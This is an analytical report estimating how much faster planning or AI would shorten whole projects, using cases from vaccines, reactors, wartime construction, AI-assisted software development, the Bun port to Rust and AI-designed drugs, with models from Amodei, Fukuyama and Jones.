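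Most influenza vaccine is grown in eggs. Sanofi's *Making the flu vaccine* describes how production for the northern winter starts with millions of eggs, each given one viral strain. Laboratories working with the WHO supply manufacturers with suitable viruses and the reagents for measuring the vaccine's strength, according to PAHO (2025), the WHO's regional office for the Americas. Every lot must pass tests before distribution, according to the FDA's *Yearly Steps to Influenza Vaccine Identification and Distribution*. For vaccines in general, quality control takes up to 70% of manufacturing time, according to *Vaccines Manufacturing* (2020) by the industry body Vaccines Europe.

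If the experts deliberate for a week and production then takes seven months, thinking takes up about 3% of the total time, so even instant deliberation would speed up the whole process by a factor of only 1.03. The experts rely on samples that laboratories collect year-round, and faster deliberation would not produce more of them. In 2019 the WHO delayed choosing one strain by four weeks, and the manufacturers accepted the delay to get a better match.

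Better predictions of which flu strains the WHO will choose could save more time than a faster meeting to choose them. CSL's *From wild influenza virus sample to seasonal vaccine* describes how the company tries to work out which strains are least likely to change and makes bulk virus for them before the WHO's announcement. If it guesses wrong, it has wasted the batch. Reliable predictions would let manufacturers start months earlier, but production would take just as long unless the technology changed. Moderna made its first batch of COVID-19 vaccine 25 days after settling the design, though that was only enough for a small trial.

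### Repeat builds of one reactor design

Nuclear reactors are a harder test of copying because each one takes years to build. Several countries have bought the same standard designs, so we can compare builders who started from much the same plans. The times below run from the first pour of structural concrete to commercial operation.

| Reactor | Design | Start | Commercial operation | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
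| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, Japan | ABWR | November 1992 | November 1996 | 4.0 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7, Japan | ABWR | July 1993 | July 1997 | 4.0 |
| Lungmen 1, Taiwan | ABWR | 1999 | Never | |
| Barakah 1, United Arab Emirates | APR-1400 | July 2012 | April 2021 | 8.7 |
| Barakah 4, United Arab Emirates | APR-1400 | July 2015 | September 2024 | 9.1 |
| Vogtle 4, United States | AP1000 | November 2013 | April 2024 | 10.4 |

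Taiwan could draw on the two Japanese reactors, which were the first of their type, but its builders ran into contract disputes and political opposition, and the government mothballed the plant in 2015. Builders put up four reactors of one design side by side at Barakah, but the fourth took slightly longer than the first. The first was largely complete by 2018 but did not get permission to load fuel until 2020, partly because its operators needed more training.

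A standard design still leaves some thinking to do for each project. Barakah's engineers had to allow for the warm water of the Persian Gulf, which cools a reactor less well. Every buyer has to satisfy its own regulator and fit the foundations to its own ground. At Vogtle, engineers were still finishing detailed drawings when construction began, and some of the resulting rework was expensive. Complete drawings would have helped. But some builders with similar plans finished in four years and others never finished, which suggests that the design rarely determined the finishing date. Even under good conditions, the physical work and testing took four years.

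### How record-speed projects saved time

During the Second World War, American shipyards built 2,710 Liberty ships, which were simple cargo ships based on an existing British design. The usual examples of fast construction on land are the Empire State Building in New York and the Pentagon, the War Department's headquarters near Washington. A recent example is Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, to train AI models.

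| Project | Interval | Time | What the interval leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Liberty ship | Keel-laying to delivery, 1941 | 244 days | Building the shipyard |
| Liberty ships, later average | Keel-laying to delivery | 42 days | Making sections in advance |
| *Robert E. Peary*, the record Liberty ship | Keel-laying to launch, 1942 | 4 days 15 hours | Making sections in advance; three days of fitting out |
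| Empire State Building | Start of construction to opening, 1930–1931 | 410 days | Design, demolition and excavation |
| Pentagon | Groundbreaking to completion, 1941–1943 | 491 days | Eight weeks of early design and argument over the site |
| Colossus, first 100,000 chips | Construction, by xAI's account, 2024 | 122 days | Making the chips; constructing the building |

The Liberty ships give the best evidence because there were so many of them and the design barely changed. Average building time fell by a factor of 5.8. Labour per ship fell by only about half, so most of the gain came from having more people work on each ship at once and from doing more of the work before the keel was laid. Yards assembled large sections elsewhere, lifted them into place by crane and welded rather than riveted them. The California yard that built the *Robert E. Peary* took this to an extreme, preparing the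 sections beforehand for what was partly a publicity stunt, and never repeated the feat.

Workers and managers also learned from each ship, but economists have probably given this learning too much credit for the rise in productivity. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that new investment in the yards explained a good part of the rise, and that quality fell as the pace increased, with some hulls cracking. A planner who had foreseen every improvement in 1941 would have built the early ships faster, but the yards would still have needed the cranes and thousands of trained welders.

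The Army saved time on the Pentagon mostly through labour, money and priority. At the peak, more than ten thousand people worked on it in shifts around the clock. The War Department negotiated a contract instead of waiting for competitive bids. Design and construction overlapped almost completely. Architects drew the first layout over a weekend in July 1941, crews broke ground on 11 September, and drawings often reached the site barely in time. By one account, an architect asked about the size of a beam and learned that the crew had installed it the day before.

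Groves, who later ran the Manhattan Project, oversaw construction of the Pentagon. The Army had promised Congress a building within a year for $35 million, but it took 16 months and cost roughly twice as much. Gordin nevertheless writes that Groves finished ahead of schedule and under budget. The eight weeks from the order for a design to groundbreaking were 10% of the total time. Removing them would have made the project 1.11 times as fast, and part of that time went on a dispute over where to build.

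Organization mattered more at the Empire State Building. The architects kept the floors as alike as possible, so crews could repeat the same tasks from floor to floor. Suppliers delivered steel to a timetable, and small railway carts distributed materials on each floor because the site had no room to store them. The owners also benefited from the Depression, when labour was plentiful and suppliers wanted orders.

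xAI saved time by moving into an empty factory instead of constructing a building. It also obtained a very large order of chips when many companies were waiting for them, and ran gas turbines on site until it could get enough power from the grid. It began running them without air permits, arguing that temporary turbines did not need them, which environmental groups disputed. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said such a project would normally take three years to plan and another year to get working. By that estimate xAI was about twelve times as fast as usual. But Huang was praising a customer, and his four years may include steps that the 122 days leave out.

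Of these causes, faster thinking could most directly replace the organization, along with the planning behind prefabrication. It would not by itself supply ten thousand workers, an empty factory or a permit exemption.

### How construction workers spend the day

Execution also includes waiting that better planning might remove. Work-sampling studies measure it by sending observers around a site at random times to record what each worker is doing. After thousands of observations, the share in each category approximates the share of the crew's time spent on it. "Direct work" means installing something, such as laying bricks or welding pipe. Support work includes reading drawings and carrying materials, and the rest is mostly waiting, walking and breaks.

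Construction workers often spend less than half the day on direct work. *Quantifying Levels of Wasted Time in Construction with Meta-Analysis* (Horman and Kenley, 2005) pooled earlier studies and estimated that an average of about 50% of time was wasted. The share can be higher at nuclear sites. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that workers were unproductive for about three quarters of their scheduled hours, due to causes including missing materials and tools, crowded work areas and crews getting in one another's way.

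In a hypothetical workday, crews spend 40% of their time on direct work, 25% on support work, 25% waiting and 10% on breaks, so useful work (direct plus support) fills 65% of the day. If better planning halved the waiting and crews used the freed time as productively as their existing work time, useful work would rise to 77.5%, a speed-up of 1.19 times. Eliminating all the waiting would give a speed-up of 1.38 times.

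These figures are probably too high for a whole project. An electrician may be idle because the concrete crew is on the critical path, and sending the electrician elsewhere would not make the concrete set sooner. How much faster thinking helps also depends on why a crew is waiting. A faster engineer can immediately help a crew that lacks instructions. If the crew is missing a valve, faster thinking helps when somebody ordered it late or put it in the wrong place, but not when the factory has a backlog. In surveys, workers tend to rank missing materials as a bigger problem than missing instructions.

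### Flyvbjerg's case for slow planning

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, argues that they usually run late because people start building too soon. He and the journalist Dan Gardner (2023) recommend the rule "think slow, act fast" in *How Big Things Get Done*. Planning costs much less than construction, and mistakes made on paper or in a computer model are easy to correct. Every extra month of construction is also another month in which a financial crisis, an election or a flood can disrupt the work. A long planning phase is therefore worthwhile if it makes construction short.

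Their examples include the Empire State Building and the Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao, whose architect, Frank Gehry, tested the design in detailed computer models before construction began. They also describe the film studio Pixar, which makes a rough version of a film, shows it to an audience inside the company and revises it. Pixar repeats this about eight times before starting the costly animation. Much of this planning is physical learning as well as thinking, because the directors need to see how people react. A faster thinker could prepare each version sooner but would still have to show it to somebody.

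If Flyvbjerg is right, thinking affects how long physical work takes, in addition to taking time itself, so s for physical work would rise above 1 as planning improved. Instant thinking would be especially valuable because a project could have years' worth of planning without the delay.

The Pentagon does not fit Flyvbjerg's argument well, since its builders started with very little planned and still finished quickly. They had enough money and wartime priority to accept the waste. The economist Albert Hirschman raised a different objection to thorough planning in the 1960s. He thought that people who foresaw all of a project's difficulties would often never begin, and that people tended to find creative solutions once they were committed. Flyvbjerg later tested this idea on about 2,000 projects and found that unexpected costs outweighed unexpected benefits in almost four fifths of them. His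 data cannot fully separate the effects of good planning from those of easy projects, though, because a simple building is both easier to plan thoroughly and quicker to construct.

### How much execution time better thinking could save

The hypothetical working day suggests that better planning might cut construction time by about 15 to 25%, if the time workers spend waiting is on the critical path. Avoiding rework could save additional time. Build times for the Liberty ships fell by far more, but with new yards and more workers.

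If better thinking also cut construction time by a quarter, the 14-year highway with four years of construction and two years of thinking would save three years instead of two, raising the speed-up from 1.17 to 1.27. The effect is larger where physical work takes up most of the time. For the Manhattan Project, also cutting a quarter of the 29 months of execution would raise the speed-up from 1.11 to 1.37. A quarter may be too low an estimate for a project with as much overlap and rework as Oak Ridge, or too high for one that was waiting for equipment.

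The software entrepreneur Patrick Collison keeps a well-known online list of fast projects, called *Fast*, which includes the Empire State Building and the Pentagon. Such famous examples show what is physically possible, but people who assume much larger savings from them overlook projects that tried the same methods and were slow. The list leaves those projects out, so it cannot show how often a method works.

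Chance alone can produce impressive records. Suppose a thousand similar projects have lognormally distributed durations with a median of four years, and about two thirds of them take between 2.7 and 6 years. The fastest would take roughly one year, even if its managers did nothing special. Someone who studied only that project might conclude that its methods made it four times faster.

One correction is to average over every project in a group instead of using the fastest. Liberty ships took 42 days on average, six times as long as the record ship's seven. For reactors, this means including Lungmen. Flyvbjerg and Gardner report that only 8.5% of the more than 16,000 projects in their database met both their budget and their schedule.

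The other correction is to check whether slow projects share the supposed cause of speed. The Pentagon's builders overlapped design and construction and finished in 16 months. Construction at Vogtle also began before the drawings were finished, but each of its two new reactors took more than ten years.

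## What happened to total duration when AI sped up part of the work

The savings calculated so far for bombs, campaigns, roads and vaccines are hypothetical, because nobody could rerun those projects with faster planners. AI tools now speed up some steps of real projects, which allows a more direct test. Ideally, researchers would give AI to a random half of similar projects and compare the finishing dates. But randomized trials have mostly measured single tasks, so the evidence on whole projects comes from observational studies, companies' accounts of their own work and press reports.

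### Software companies and open-source developers

Software should be a favourable case because it requires no construction or patient recruitment, but new code still goes through several stages before anyone uses it. A developer writes the code, saving it in small steps called commits, then submits a finished set of changes as a pull request. Colleagues review the pull request before merging it into the main version. Later, the team packages many merged changes into a release.

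Trials have measured the first of these stages best. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined experiments at three companies, each of which gave a random group of developers an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Across 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. He, Agarwal and colleagues review other trials in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). In some, developers using AI finished isolated tasks 21 to 56% faster, but in one, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower. These trials tested tools from early 2025 or earlier, which did much less on their own than current ones.

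He and colleagues then studied a whole organization. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a twelve-month goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. The researchers followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed to account for other changes at the company.

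The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The main estimate of AI's own effect is a 1.46-fold increase, but this is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. With two stricter methods, the estimated average increase was 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also warn that the company had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so its gains are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

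The study also measured how long each pull request took. It compared those the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size.

| Phase | Time for AI-written pull requests, compared with others |
|---|---|
| First commit to submission | 3% shorter |
| Submission to first human review | 15% longer |
| First human review to merging or closing | 20% longer |
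| First commit to merging or closing | 22% longer |

The researchers estimated each row separately, so the last row is not a sum or average of the others. The first row probably understates how much faster AI writes code, because a tool may do most of the writing before the first commit. AI-written changes may also have been more complicated in ways that their size does not show. But one would expect the delay from the reviewers' workload alone. The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

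The company's output therefore rose although individual changes did not arrive sooner. A company that hired twice as many developers and reviewers could likewise double its throughput, the number of changes it merges per month, while each change took as long as before. Someone who wants a particular feature by a certain date cares about how long that feature takes.

### From commits to releases

Even throughput rises less at the later stages. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The figures below are for developers who used all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer,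 and agents that carry out a task alone.

| What the researchers counted | Level after adopting AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The speed-up formula gives a rough idea of what share of the work AI accelerated. Suppose that preparing a release consists of coding and everything else, that coding became 2.8 times faster, and that developers therefore produced releases 1.3 times as fast. Then

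1.3 = 1 / ((1−p) + p/2.8),

so p = (1 − 1/1.3) / (1 − 1/2.8), or about 36%. With that share, even instant coding could raise the rate of releases to only 1.56 times the original. If lines of code are a better measure of coding speed, s is 17.3 instead of 2.8, p falls to 24%, and the limit falls to 1.32.

These shares are only illustrative, since the formula applies to duration and the study measured throughput. A team with 30% more releases may have started more projects at once and finished each one no sooner. The releases may also have contained more than before, in which case the formula underestimates how much faster the work went. Some of the extra commits may have been small or wasteful changes that saved no time.

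Demirer and colleagues describe the bottleneck using the elasticity of substitution, an economic measure of how well, in this case, extra AI output can replace human effort at the next stage. They estimate it at 0.25, where zero would mean no replacement is possible. The speed-up formula is equivalent to a value of 0.5, because it assumes that people move the hours they save on coding into the later stages. If their model is simplified by treating all the later stages as one, a value of 0.25 limits releases to about 1.33 times their original level, so developers would already have had nearly all the benefit of faster coding.

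Users may be another bottleneck. The study also tracked four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

Developers describe larger speedups than these results show. MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer teaches, quotes him as saying that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day. Both the reports and the results can be right if the task that took a day was a small part of getting a product to users.

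### The port of Bun to Rust

Jarred Sumner used AI to translate Bun, his set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in 11 days. Most of Bun was written in Zig, which leaves programmers to free memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so caused many of its crashes. The compiler for Rust, the new language, catches many of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he ran about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude model at a time to translate 535,496 lines. He started on 3 May 2026 and merged the result on 14 May.

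Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year for the port. By that estimate, the port was 33 times as fast. But he was not yet confident enough to release it when he merged it.

| Dates in 2026 | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May to 14 May | Translation, repair and testing, up to the merge | 11 days |
| 14 May to 17 June | Security reviews and fixes, up to the first use in Anthropic's own coding tool | 34 days |
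| 17 June to 20 August | Further work, up to the first stable release | 64 days |

Bun (2026) dates the stable release to 20 August, 98 days after the merge. If a translation by hand had taken a year and then needed the same 98 days, the project would have taken 463 days instead of 109, so AI made it 4.2 times as fast. If Sumner's year already includes preparing the release, the factor is 3.3. Both figures may be too low, because the release also contained new features unrelated to the port, such as image tools and browser automation. If the project is instead counted as finished when Anthropic's tool first used the port, and the time from the merge to that use is added to the year, the factor is about 9. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, examined his own copy of that tool in July and found a version of Bun that the team had not yet released, which supports Sumner's account.

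Writing the code took up little of the 11 days. According to Sumner's log, the agents added almost 800,000 lines on 4 May alone, and the finished port added just over a million. "Absolutely none of it worked yet," he writes. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an outside account in the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, puts the writing at about two days and correcting the compiler errors at about 12 hours. Most of the remaining time went on getting the program to run, passing the tests on six kinds of computer and cleaning up. If the writing had taken no time, the project would therefore have taken about nine days instead of 11, a speed-up of 1.22 times.

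Some of the rest was physical learning, in that the agents had to run the code on a machine and wait to find out whether it worked. Some tests took more than a minute, others read and wrote gigabytes of data, and the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times. At one point a single slow search could freeze the disk for minutes.

The project also had advantages that most projects lack. The agents were copying a finished design, as Tupolev's engineers did with the B-29, and they could use an existing set of more than a million checks to test whether the copy behaved like the original. Sumner made the few large decisions himself and spent much of the 11 days watching the agents and correcting their instructions. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices.

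Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so his account is a company's report on its own product. The year of work by hand is also a guess. Sumner says the team could not have stopped fixing bugs for that long, and would realistically have kept patching the old code instead. For a project of this kind, AI may matter more because it makes the work worth starting than because it gets the work done sooner.

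### AI-designed drugs

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. On 7 July 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of the drug's phase III trial, the company's first.

Insilico says it takes an average of 12 to 18 months to choose a candidate for preclinical work, compared with the usual 2.5 to 4 years. Saving those one to three years would make the 13.5-year project that Paul and colleagues modelled 1.08 to 1.29 times as fast. The company supplied both its own time and the usual one, though, and its average covers only programmes that produced a candidate.

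The trials take as long as they would for any other drug. In phase IIa, 71 patients took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. In phase III, the company plans to enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks. The two treatment periods add up to 64 weeks, or almost 15 months, about as long as Insilico says it needs to find a candidate. Even a patient who joined phase III on the first day cannot finish before July 2027. If recruitment takes the 16 months that IQVIA reported as the average, the last patient will finish around November 2028, and the regulator will still have to review the results.

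The interval between trials was also long. The phase IIa results appeared in a journal in 2025, and phase III began in the second half of 2026. Better analysis might have shortened this interval, though it could not have provided the year of patient data.

The phase IIa trial gave randomized evidence on the drug's safety and an early sign of benefit. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took the highest daily dose all at once and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those who took the placebo. The trial did not test AI's effect on the schedule, because it had no comparison group of drugs that people had designed without AI. The press coverage adds little on this point. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reports what the company's chief executive told journalists at a briefing, including his hope that the drug will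 be the first of its kind.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, often appears on lists of drugs designed with AI or other computer methods. On 18 December 2025, the medical news outlet AJMC (2025) reported that the drug had met its goals in phase III and that Takeda intended to begin applying for approval in fiscal year 2026. On 28 July 2026, 222 days later, AJMC (2026) reported further results and described the application to the FDA as still planned. Part of that time probably went on collecting more data, since the December report covered safety up to week 24 and the July report covered responses up to week 60. Preparing the application is one of the few late steps that faster drafting could shorten directly, but it would not shorten the wait for week 60 data.

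AI could still change how many drugs reach patients. Insilico reports that it has nominated 31 candidates, that regulators have cleared 13 for human trials, and that eight are in phase I. Finding candidates faster gives the company more of them to test, and one may reach patients earlier than the company's first choice would have. But each candidate needs its own trials, and more candidates must share the same money, trial sites and patients.

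### Permitting and military planning

AI tools for environmental permitting help applicants and officials draft documents, sort public comments and find earlier studies. Judging such a tool requires measuring the time to a draft, to a decision and to the start of construction, since time saved on the draft may be lost before construction starts. In the rough breakdown of a 14-year highway project, preliminary design and environmental review contained nine months of thinking. If AI did that thinking ten times faster, and all nine months had been delaying the road, it would open about eight months sooner, making the whole project 1.05 times as fast.

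Military exercises have a similar limitation. In the US Air Force's DASH experiments, software helps battle managers choose what to do in simulated combat. Such experiments can measure how quickly a team decides and whether the decision is sound, but not whether a real operation would start sooner, because nobody in them has to load ships, call up reservists or wait for the tide.

Of the campaigns described earlier, Desert Storm would probably have benefited most from such software, since a finished plan might have brought the attack forward by up to 34 days.

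### Whether organizations are rearranging the work

All this evidence comes from organizations that adopted AI recently, and most of them added it to procedures designed for people. The gains could grow once those procedures change. He and colleagues compare AI with the computers that companies bought between the 1970s and 1990s, which raised productivity only after the companies reorganized their work and trained their staff.

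Their data are consistent with a slow adjustment. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and then kept growing. The estimated effect was 1.51 times after three months, 1.55 after six and 1.99 after nine. But better AI models came out in the same period, and the researchers could not separate the effect of the new models from that of experience.

The company also changed how it reviewed code. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the study, the company began approving some changes automatically. The slowest tenth of pull requests took longer and longer until a peak in 2025, when they took at least 66 hours. That threshold fell in early 2026.

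But the reviews themselves were no faster than before. Among pull requests that a person reviewed and commented on, the same threshold was about 63 hours before the surge, peaked near 114 and was still about 73 in 2026. The share of merged changes reviewed this way at this company fell from 48% to 21%. Suppose a change takes 70 hours with a thorough human review and 10 without. That shift alone would cut the average time from 39 hours to 23.

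The same has happened in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) compares pull requests that people wrote with AI help to those they wrote alone. The AI-assisted ones closed faster on average, and 79% of those that developers merged had no review or comment from anyone else. This differs from the delays that He and colleagues found, probably because there was often no reviewer to wait for. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests from AI agents in popular projects, though maintainers may have read some without commenting.

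The trend is strongest among people who run many agents at once. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. When a pull request was written without AI, someone other than its author reviewed it about 80% of the time. For people running many agents, the rate fell below 30%, or to 40% counting only projects that were active throughout. Part of that gap predates the agents, because others reviewed only about 50% of the same people's work in early 2024.

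Whether this saves time overall depends on what the missing reviews would have caught. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that were later reversed, and developers did not have to fix their AI-written code unusually often in the two weeks after submitting it. Those measures would miss faults that take months to appear. On the Bun port, Sumner replaced most human review with pairs of AI reviewers whose only job was to find errors, backed by the existing tests. The team still found 19 new faults afterwards and has fixed them all.

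Drug developers have less freedom to rearrange their work, because regulators decide what evidence they need. Still, Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that in China Insilico decided to skip phase IIb, the larger trial that usually follows a small phase IIa, and go straight to phase III. Skipping it could save more time than speeding up the chemistry any further, but the company could have done the same with a drug designed without AI. It also means that the company is basing a 320-patient trial on 12 weeks of results from 71 people, divided among three doses and a placebo.

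## Using the historical shares as a base rate for faster thinking

A forecaster can start from the shares in past projects to estimate how much time a new project would save with faster thinking. The table gives a speed-up limit for each share. The narrow shares are rough, and some are only upper bounds.

| Undertaking | Interval | Broad share | Limit | Narrow share | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
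| Manhattan Project | Bush's report to Trinity | 31% | 1.45 | About 10% | 1.11 |
| Overlord | Start of planning to first sailing | 43% | 1.74 | 0–15% | 1.00–1.17 |
| Torch | Start of planning to Axis surrender | 36% | 1.57 | At most 8% | 1.09 |
| Market Garden | Start of planning to end | 44% | 1.78 | At most 44% | 1.78 |
| Inchon | Start of planning to end | 81% | 5.19 | About 0% | 1.00 |
| Desert Storm | Start of planning to end | 74% | 3.88 | At most 21% | 1.26 |
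| Iraq, 2003 | Start of planning to end of main fighting | 92% | 12.2 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Major US highway | Start of planning to end of construction | 68–78% | 3.2–4.5 | About 14% | 1.17 |
| New drug | Search for a compound to approval | 41% | 1.69 | About 19% | 1.24 |
| Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine | Genetic sequence to authorization | 19% | 1.23 | 0.6–12% | 1.01–1.14 |

The broad shares give limits from 1.2 to 12, while all but one of the known narrow shares give limits of 1.26 or less. A high broad share does not imply a high narrow one. Inchon had a broad share of 81%, but a finished plan would have saved almost no time because the troops were not ready. Market Garden had a much lower broad share, but its narrow share may have been the highest because its troops were already in place.

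The Soviet copies of American weapons suggest higher figures. Having the design made the work roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast, which corresponds to a share of 33 to 44%. But the copiers also got the results of other people's tests, so these figures include learning from physical tests as well as thinking.

### Choosing a reference class

The average broad share in the table is about 53%, which gives a limit of 2.1. Averaging the ten limits instead gives 3.4, and leaving out Iraq lowers that to 2.4. None of these averages describes a typical project, because the cases were timed differently and waited for different things.

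A better way to choose a reference class is to look for past projects that had the same kind of delay that the new one will probably face.

| What will probably hold the project up | Nearest cases | Narrow share |
|---|---|---|
| Troops, ships or materials that are not ready | Overlord, Torch, Inchon, Manhattan Project | 0–15% |
| Permits, land, money and public consent | US highways | About 14% |
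| Tests in people | New drugs, Moderna's vaccine | 1–19% |
| Agreement on a plan before more forces can move | Desert Storm | At most 21% |
| Only the plan, because everything else is in place | Market Garden | At most 44% |

Choosing a historical comparison by subject can mislead. The two artificial harbours the Allies built for Overlord are poor guides to a civilian port, whose owner has to get permits and cannot requisition tugs. Moderna's vaccine is a good comparison for a vaccine against a virus from a well-studied family, but a vaccine against a virus from an unstudied family probably needs years of laboratory work first, which makes it more like a new drug.

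The forecaster also has to use the same starting and finishing events as the reference class. If a new highway already has its permits, the 14% share does not apply, because most of the waiting is over and thinking may take up a larger or smaller share of the time that remains. When two classes seem equally suitable, keeping both shares as a range is safer than averaging them.

The table has no good match for work done entirely on computers. The rise in software releases after developers adopted AI suggests that coding made up 24 to 36% of the work, but that estimate treats a change in output as a change in duration.

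### Amodei and Fukuyama on the limits of intelligence

The base rate assumes that everything except thinking stays as slow as before. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has discussed when that might stop being true. Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies. He rejects the idea that it would transform the world within days, and also the idea that it would add very little. His guess is that five things would limit it:

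- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals grow no faster for a clever scientist, and many experiments have to follow one another, so a project may have a minimum duration.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for even a powerful AI to predict much further ahead than people can.
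- Laws, habits and governments restrict what anyone can do.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

Most of these limits correspond to physical learning, physical work or institutional waiting. The third limit instead restricts how good a plan can be, because no planner in January 1944 could have forecast the weather for D-Day.

Amodei expects these limits to be tight at first and to loosen as the AI finds ways around them. For example, it might invent a laboratory test that replaces experiments on live animals, or help improve the system of clinical trials. He says the key question is how fast this happens and in what order.

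In biology, he thinks that more talented researchers could make major discoveries at least ten times as often, because a small number of people make most major discoveries, many could have come years earlier, and most do not depend on one another. For example, scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes.

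The history of the atomic bomb offers some support, since Peierls and Frisch's calculations could have reached Washington up to a year sooner. But developing a way around a limit often takes a long project. For example, the 100 Days Mission would shorten the response to an epidemic by developing prototype vaccines in advance, which requires laboratory work and human trials. The base rate is therefore most useful for projects that start soon, before people have had time to develop such workarounds.

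Amodei also thinks that factors other than intelligence would eventually limit even smarter AI. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, asks how anyone can be confident that most of his bottlenecks have no workaround. Nobody can prove that, but to estimate the time saved, a forecaster needs to name a specific workaround and estimate how long it would take to develop.

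The political scientist Francis Fukuyama is more doubtful. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (2025), he argues that a lack of intelligence doesn't hold back economic growth. Land, water and energy are limited, and designers have to build things, see them fail and try again. His main example is clean water in a poor city. Engineers already know what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more, workers fear for their jobs, shopkeepers object to torn-up streets, and armed gangs profit from reselling water. He writes that a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles and still have no way to overcome them.

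The highway figures support his point about politics, since an estimated 6.5 of the ten years before construction went to institutional waiting. But "no way" is too strong, because North Carolina cut permit processing from years to months by involving agencies earlier. He also claims that no amount of superintelligence could simulate how material objects behave. That may be true of a perfect simulation, but an imperfect one can still make some of the tests unnecessary, and his own essay credits the AI system AlphaFold with solving protein-folding problems that earlier technologies could not.

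### Jones's model of bottlenecks

The economist Benjamin Jones turned Amodei's question into a model of research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), the effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how badly weak tasks hold back the rest. A number θ (theta) measures the strength of these bottlenecks. If r is the output of each task, overall progress is proportional to

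R = (average of r^θ)^(1/θ).

With θ = 1 this is an ordinary average, so a very high output on one task makes up for low output on others. With θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low outputs pull down strongly. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest output.

Amdahl's law is a special case. Suppose every task starts with an output of 1 and a share p of the tasks is thinking. Thinking then becomes s times as productive, while everyone keeps the same people, money and equipment on each task. With θ = −1,

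R = 1 / (p/s + (1−p)/1) = 1 / ((1−p) + p/s),

which is the speed-up formula.

Jones's own results are higher because he assumes a laboratory can move money between inputs. In his model, machines and other non-labour inputs are about a third of research spending. If they became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, research would go 1.5 times as fast. But the laboratory could then move that third of its budget to the other inputs and spend 1.5 times as much on them, so research would go 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast.

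Moving money from design to construction would help less in most physical projects, because design is cheap compared with construction. If design costs 10% of the budget, making it free would let the owner spend only 11% more on the rest of the project. Some of that money might pay for a second crew, but concrete would still take as long to set.

Jones also finds that the number of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. Suppose AI made the existing machine tasks infinitely productive and also took over some of the tasks that people do now. With θ = −1, taking over a quarter of those tasks would make progress at most four times as fast, while taking over 90% would make it up to 225 times as fast. AI would need to take over about half of them to make progress ten times as fast. By this reasoning, a faster planner would speed up a harbour or highway project much less than machines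 that could also survey, dredge and build.

The evidence for θ = −1 is reasonable but indirect. Jones cites a study he co-wrote of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, in which the median estimate was about −1. However, those estimates come from variation in the people doing the research rather than in the machines. He also points out that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast. The study of software releases by Demirer and colleagues implies a θ of about −3. With inputs fixed, a one-third share would then allow a speed-up of at most 1.14, compared with 1.5 under Amdahl's law.

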